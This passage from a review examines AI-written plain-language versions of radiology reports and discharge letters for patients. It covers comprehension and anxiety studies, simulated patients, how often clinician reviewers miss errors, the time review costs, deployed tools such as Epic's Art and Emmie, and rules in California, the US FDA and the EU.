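The study had no comparison group, and everyone read the conventional report first. Some of the fall in anxiety may be the shock wearing off, or patients giving the answer they thought the staff wanted. Sun and colleagues call the 36% reduction an upper bound. Patients were also still more anxious at the end than before they had read anything.

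The scores are also strangely uniform. The first two averages and their standard deviations (0.49 and 1.46) are exactly what would result if 62 patients had gone from 8 to 19 and the other 38 from 9 to 22. The paper's percentage rises for older and younger patients fit the same pattern. Real answers to an anxiety questionnaire normally vary far more, so someone should check the individual forms before anyone relies on these numbers.

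RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a survey with a similar design from the University of California, San Francisco. In it, 1,815 online volunteers read three lung cancer screening reports, each followed by a ChatGPT version that a radiologist had checked. After reading the ChatGPT versions, they reported better understanding, less anxiety, and more willingness to wait for their appointment instead of phoning the doctor that day. But the simplified version always came second, so by then the readers had also spent twice as long with the information.

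The brain scan trial avoided this problem because each person read only one version. Anxiety was nearly the same in the two groups, at 3.24 and 3.23. People who understood more were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18). Understanding could plausibly cause worry sometimes, since a plain letter can make bad news harder to miss, but the correlation doesn't prove that it did.

A fall in anxiety is therefore ambiguous, because a letter that wrongly calls a patient's lump harmless would also calm her. To count relief as a benefit, researchers need to show that the relieved patients also know what is wrong with them.

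### Simulated patients as a check

Studies with people are slow, so some developers have a language model play the patient instead. In *DischargeSim* (2025), one model explains a hospital stay to another, which plays patients with different levels of education and health literacy. Patient comprehension is one of the benchmark's measures. The low-literacy patient in *DischargeBench* (2026) misreads dosing intervals, depends on relatives to interpret medical information and nods along to hide confusion. A pipeline could include a simulated patient like this as another agent and revise each letter until that patient understands it.

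Simulated readers can stand in for patients only if they get confused where people do. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 99 members of the general public, recruited through the online panel Prolific. Each read three of four real discharge summaries and answered ten questions about each one. Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered the same questions while playing people of a given age, sex, ethnicity and education.

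For each question, the researchers counted how many steps apart the most common human answer and the most common simulated answer were on the list of options. For comparison, they split each human group in half at random and measured the distance between the halves.

| Questions and group | Models against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and difficulty, no college degree | 1.13–1.63 | 0.38 |
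| Clarity and difficulty, college degree | 0.75–1.25 | 0.65 |
| Content, no college degree | 0.66–0.91 | 0.44 |
| Content, college degree | 0.59–0.88 | 0.36 |

The models were worst at predicting how clear or difficult readers would find a text. They also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. In a follow-up test on one long and difficult summary, people chose two of the less favourable options in 23% of their answers about clarity. The two models tested never chose either, even when the researchers had them reason through the reader's point of view first.

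The evidence that simulation fails especially for less educated readers is weaker. On the content questions, all four models matched graduates better than non-graduates, but only by 0.03 to 0.19 of a step. On clarity, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse for non-graduates (by 0.88), while GPT-5.2 did slightly better for them. Each clarity figure is based on only eight questions. The study grouped people by education, not reading ability, and none of them was answering about their own illness. We don't know how well the models would imitate a patient who can barely read the letter, though there is little reason to expect them to do better.

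Some of the content questions were also closer to self-ratings than to tests of comprehension. For example, the answer to "Do you know your diagnosis?" shows only whether a reader thinks she knows it.

In a pipeline, a simulated patient is more useful for catching unclear letters than for approving clear ones. If a language model can't find the appointment in a letter, the letter needs work. But a person may still be lost when the model finds everything, because the model has medical knowledge, such as what an adenoma is, even when it is instructed to pretend otherwise. A loop that stops once the simulated patient passes the letter will therefore tend to stop too early. The simulated patient's questions also need to come from the source report, because a simulated patient that sees only the letter can't notice that the letter leaves out a scan.

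### Who is missing, and what nobody has measured

These studies include few of the people who most need a plain letter. Alabed and colleagues found that participants tended to be younger, English-speaking and better educated, and that only two of the 38 studies reported ethnicity. They say that 40% of adults in the UK struggle with health content. Only one of Ma and colleagues' 99 participants was 65 or older. Studies miss people who don't use computers when they recruit online, and people who can't read the questions when they use written questionnaires.

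Trials in hospitals can have the same gap. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for two randomised trials in the neurosurgery department at Dresden. AI-INFOCARE is for outpatients about to discuss treatment, and AI-MEDTALK is for inpatients going home after an operation. Each aims for 300 patients, half of whom receive a plain version of their referral or discharge document before they talk to the doctor. A Claude-based system writes the plain version, and a person checks it against the original. Both trials exclude people who can't read, whose German is too limited, or who are too anxious to complete the forms.

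The main outcome is how patients rate the conversation with their doctor. The researchers also record how long the conversation takes and how difficult the doctor found it. Patients report their own understanding in a single question, and the study does not follow them after the day of the conversation. The team expected to publish the results in summer 2026. These results can show whether plain letters lead to better conversations, but not whether patients understood correctly or what they did at home. One researcher is affiliated with Simply Onno, the company that makes the system.

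PALLADS, another registered trial in Germany, tests whether simplified discharge summaries make patients more active in their own care. A discharge trial at NYU is also registered (NCT06711458).

None of the reader studies described here counted missed appointments, medicines taken wrongly or returns to hospital, which are the harms that plain letters should prevent. These harms are common enough to measure. Holderried and colleagues cite earlier research in which 49% of patients experienced at least one medical error after discharge, most often involving medicines, diagnostic tests or the follow-up of results.

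Measuring outcomes such as missed appointments takes a larger trial than most of these. Suppose that 20% of patients normally miss a follow-up appointment and that a good letter would cut this to 15%. A trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while each Dresden trial plans for 150.

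## Release to patients: clinician review, working systems and the rules

A hospital that wants to send lay rewrites to patients has to decide whether a clinician should read each one first. Most researchers who have audited rewrites think a clinician should, but some of the software's developers doubt that hospitals can sustain this review for every letter.

### The dispute over reading every letter

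The first argument for less clinician review is the volume of messages. Stanford's patient portal carried 246,588 message threads between patients and clinicians over three months, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an automatic checker for AI-drafted replies because they thought review by clinicians can't scale and doesn't prevent harm in time.

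Review also causes delay. Naidu and colleagues report that the heavy editing in the randomised trial of Bard contributed to median waits of 2.94 to 4.21 days. Under the Cures Act, most American patients could have read the source report alone by then.

Patients can't check a letter against a report they don't understand. Naidu and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports using drafts that clinicians correct, but not releasing drafts without supervision. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family doctor who helps develop AI-drafted replies there, says he doesn't foresee a time when the portal can answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

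It is fair to compare an unreviewed letter with what the patient would otherwise have, which is often an unexplained report. But a clear letter that wrongly tells her she needs no more tests removes the reason to ask somebody that a confusing report would have given her.

Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, try to accommodate both sides. They accept that emergency physicians can't reasonably review everything a model writes. They would have nurses or quality coordinators check low-risk text, physicians decide on high-risk or disputed text, and medical directors periodically audit the whole system. But they still want a clinician to sign off on every set of discharge instructions before release.

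For scan reports, the reviewer could be the radiologist or the doctor who ordered the scan. The radiologist has seen the images and might notice if the source report names the wrong side. The ordering doctor knows why the patient had the scan and what will happen next. If a model adds "Your doctor will arrange this scan for you", only the ordering doctor's team can say whether that is true. The ordering doctor also has to read the result already, so reviewing the letter adds less work. This makes the ordering doctor the better choice for most letters, as long as they check the letter against the report.

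### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Mandatory review protects patients only if reviewers notice mistakes. Biro, Handley and colleagues tested this in a simulation, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care doctors answered patient messages using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

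Twenty doctors and four errors give only a rough estimate, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive the replies. But research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, supports the same conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using advice they believed came from a new AI product. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

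Those radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so having the evidence at hand doesn't guarantee that a reviewer relies on it. Reviewers of lay rewrites may do better, because comparing two short texts is easier than reading a mammogram, but neither experiment tested this.

The amount of editing clinicians do is an ambiguous measure of quality. Naidu and colleagues found that professionals had to correct up to 80% of outputs in controlled settings but fewer than 10% in observational studies. The observational studies may have used better models or easier reports, or their clinicians may have left more errors uncorrected.

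*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* also warns that reviewing large numbers of generated notes causes fatigue and, over time, a loss of skill. It suggests that the physician write and the model check instead. For patient letters, this would remove most of the benefit, because clinicians have no time to write them. A quicker compromise would be for the clinician to note the one or two facts that the patient must not miss, and only then open the draft. With the invented CT report, she would then look for the adrenal scan instead of judging whether a fluent letter seems right.

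### What review costs in time

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of editing, compared models' draft replies to patients' messages with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A judge model searched each draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Precision was the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall was the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained.

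Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the commercial models, using a prompt that described eight themes of a good reply, such as empathy and questions about symptoms. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician would have had to delete four-fifths of the draft and add more than half of the content to arrive at her own reply. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the combined score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing.

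Much of that editing would reflect taste. One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another, scored 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini's score. A good draft can therefore score badly because the doctor would have written something else.

The university's announcement warns that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing from scratch. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the amount of editing but did not time anyone, and Dartmouth lists measuring actual editing time as future work. Burdick guesses that drafts help substantially only when doctors edit less than 30% of the content.

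Studies of clinicians at work show modest use and little saving:

- In New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply.
- Reading a draft as well as the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, according to an estimate by researchers whom TechTarget quotes.
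- In a pilot trial in Kyoto, doctors wrote discharge summaries for simulated patients about a minute faster when they started from a model's draft, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. Referral letters took longer with a draft, as *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of drafted replies and found similarly mixed results. In live pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly all drafts needed edits, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

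These results apply only partly to lay rewrites, because a reply requires a clinical decision. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. The source report fixes the content of a rewrite, so a good rewrite should need less editing. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* tested letters explaining expert recommendations on cancer treatment. Clinicians rated most drafts as needing low to moderate editing, but more of them were unwilling than eager to recommend the drafts to colleagues.

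In another respect, the comparison is too favorable to rewrites. Someone has to answer a patient's message whether or not there is a draft, so a draft can save time. But in most hospitals nobody writes a plain version of a scan report, so every minute spent reviewing one is new work. At one minute each, reviewing rewrites for all 391,713 exams at the Stanford and Duke children's hospitals would have taken about 6,500 hours over nearly two years, roughly the full working time of two clinicians. Large hospitals can afford that, but a minute is enough only for a short report. Carefully comparing a long discharge summary with its rewrite could take many times longer.

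### Reading only the flagged letters

Between full review and none, a hospital could have software check every letter and send only the suspicious ones to a clinician. Suppose that a pipeline produces 1,000 letters and that 72 contain an error, in line with the pooled rate of 7.2% from the audits. Suppose also that the checker catches 80% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

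faulty letters flagged = 0.8 × 72 ≈ 58

sound letters flagged = 0.1 × 928 ≈ 93

Clinicians would read about 150 letters, about 93 of them needlessly, and about 14 faulty letters would go out without review. Reading every letter looks much safer only if the readers are reliable. The last column of the table is based on readers catching a third of the errors in the letters they read, about the same share as the doctors caught in the simulation by Biro and colleagues.

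| Arrangement | Letters read | Faulty letters sent if readers catch every error | Faulty letters sent if readers catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Flagged letters only | 150 | 14 | 53 |
| Every letter | 1,000 | 0 | 48 |

With readers like that, reviewing all 1,000 letters would stop only five more faulty letters than reviewing 150. A flag may also make people read more closely, especially if it marks the doubtful sentence. If clinicians caught 90% of the errors in flagged letters, about 20 faulty letters would go out, far fewer than with inattentive review of everything. In general, with this checker, flagged review stops more errors whenever

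0.8 × share caught in flagged letters > share caught when reading every letter

The calculation depends heavily on the checker catching 80% of faulty letters, and real checkers may catch fewer. Chen and colleagues had a physician review 100 drafted replies, and the physician found errors in 57. Their better checker, which could consult similar past messages and the clinicians' answers, flagged only 36 drafts, so it caught at most 63% of the faulty ones. The team also deliberately included many flagged drafts in the sample, which makes the checker look more sensitive than it would be on ordinary messages. If a checker for patient letters caught 63%, about 27 of the 72 faulty letters would go out unread.

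The errors that slip through would also be the ones that are hardest for software to detect, such as a missing recommendation. A hospital could look for them by spot-checking unflagged letters, but in the example only 14 of those 850 letters are faulty. A sample of 50 would contain no faulty letters about four times in ten.

### Systems already in use

Stanford's hospital has a tool that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to draft plain-language comments on laboratory, imaging and pathology results. A physician reviews every draft, edits it if necessary and sends it (Armitage, 2025, *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*). Ten primary care physicians tried the tool for a month, and 24 then used it for two months.

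A wider pilot followed in early 2025. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93 of the 244 clinicians who used the tool at least once answered a survey. Of the 93 respondents, 72% found the tool useful for laboratory results and 63% for imaging. Their median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result, with individual estimates ranging from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. Of their 16 written comments on accuracy, 13 were negative, and some clinicians complained that drafts skipped abnormal values.

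Shah and colleagues did not count errors or ask patients what they understood, and clinicians who disliked the tool may have been less likely to answer the survey. However, 42% of respondents said they felt motivated to send patients comments more often, which suggests a benefit beyond saving time.

Epic, which makes hospital record software and the MyChart patient portal, sells a similar feature within Art, its assistant for clinicians. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, says Art has helped its staff write more than 55,000 messages about results. Clinicians review and edit the drafts. Those who started from a draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment, and their patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results.

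Nine seconds is much less than the minute Stanford's clinicians thought they saved, though the two hospitals may have measured different things. The fall in messages is more impressive, but clinicians choose when to use a draft and may do so for simple results that raise few questions anyway. A letter that wrongly reassured patients would also reduce questions, and Memorial Hermann's announcement gives no error rate.

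Epic's assistant for patients, Emmie, has no such review. Reid Health (2026), the second American health system to launch it, invites patients to ask "What does this test result mean?" and promises an immediate, personalised answer based on their records. Sutter Health's patient FAQ, *Emmie*, says the assistant can summarise notes and results but does not diagnose or give personalised medical advice. The chats don't become part of the legal medical record, and the patient's clinicians don't see them. Patients can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but someone whom Emmie had wrongly reassured would have no reason to give a thumbs-down.

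Neither health system gives outcome data for Emmie. The nearest evidence is from UC San Diego, where more than 120 people tried chatting with an AI about test results. Three-quarters said they were very or extremely likely to use it again, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’*. People with less education rated it higher. These ratings are an encouraging sign of demand, but they don't measure whether the answers were correct.

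The NHS is moving more slowly in England. Its plans for the NHS App include helping users view and understand test results (Global Government Forum, *NHS App Roadmap highlights latest pilots, priorities and plans*, 2026). A health minister told Parliament that the app's content follows a style guide with a target reading age of nine to 11 (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). The guide covers the app's own wording but not the hospital letters shown in it, which stay as their authors wrote them.

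In November 2026, a team was working on a short explanation to accompany results for HPV, the virus that cervical screening looks for. Roberto (2026), a team member, writes in the work diary *Week 119* that the hard part is deciding who writes and approves the content, who builds it into the app and who takes it through clinical assurance. People would approve the text once for everyone who gets that result, as with a library of explanations. There are no outcome data yet.

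### When patients use a chatbot themselves

Patients can also paste a report into a consumer chatbot, where no clinician reviews the answer. American subscribers to Claude's paid plans can instead connect their laboratory results and health records and have the model explain them in plain language, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*.

Hospitals cite this as a reason to offer their own assistants. Muhammad Siddiqui, Reid Health's chief information officer, says that free chatbots can help but may sound certain when they are incomplete or wrong. He argues that a tool inside the portal is safer because it can use the patient's chart. Access to the chart should help with some questions, such as whether a nodule appeared on earlier scans, but a model with that access can still change "likely adenoma" to "adenoma".

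Hospital systems and consumer chatbots differ more clearly on privacy. HIPAA binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't protect a report that a patient gives to a consumer chatbot. Responsibility differs too. A patient who pastes in a report knows she is using a machine, but a letter in the hospital's portal carries the hospital's authority, and she may reasonably assume that somebody has read it.

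Naidu and colleagues say that patients' direct use of language models is largely unevaluated. The brain scan trial in the previous section came close to imitating it, since the researchers simply asked ChatGPT to explain a report. Readers' tested understanding improved only slightly. A hospital deciding whether to release unreviewed rewrites would need to know how many of its patients already use a chatbot. If most do, rewrites that the hospital has at least tested may reduce the number of errors that reach them, but if few do, the rewrites will add errors.

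### What the rules require

California has the most specific rule. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The message must include clear instructions for reaching a human and a notice that AI generated it. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

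The duty does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A California hospital can release lay rewrites without review if it labels them. The exemption gives hospitals a reason to review letters, but the law does not specify how careful the review must be. If reviewers miss as much as the doctors did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, many faulty letters would reach patients without the warning that might have prompted them to ask about the contents.

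The American College of Radiology has written a handout, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, that a hospital could send with its rewrites. It tells patients that the AI works from the radiologist's final report and does not look at the images, that the summary may contain a mistake, and that the original report remains the official record. It also warns that the AI may not understand why the doctor ordered the test. The handout doesn't say whether a clinician has checked the summary, which patients need to know to decide how far to trust it.

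The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, but only if it supports health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so a tool that addresses patients can't use that exclusion. Another part of the section excludes software that displays test results, a professional's findings and general information about them, unless the software is intended "to interpret or analyze" them. The FDA's policy on device software functions also excludes software for general patient education, even when it selects the material to suit the patient.

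There is therefore a reasonable argument that a tool that only restates a radiologist's report in plain words is not a medical device. The argument is weaker if the tool also tells patients how serious a finding is or what to do about it, as the prompt in the GPT-5 shoulder audit asked the model to do. The line between restating a finding and interpreting it is unclear, and Naidu and colleagues say that American, British and EU regulators offer limited guidance on patient-facing tools that don't diagnose.

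In the EU, whether a rewriting tool counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer declares. The Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions falls into class IIa or higher, and an outside body must assess it. A tool sold only to make text easier to read might fall outside the regulation, but one that advises patients on follow-up would probably be covered.

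The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, builds on that classification. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs such an outside assessment. Its makers must then design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the Act mentions the danger of automation bias. Providers must also make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty clearly covers a chatbot like Emmie, but it fits a finished letter less well because the patient doesn't converse with the system that wrote it.
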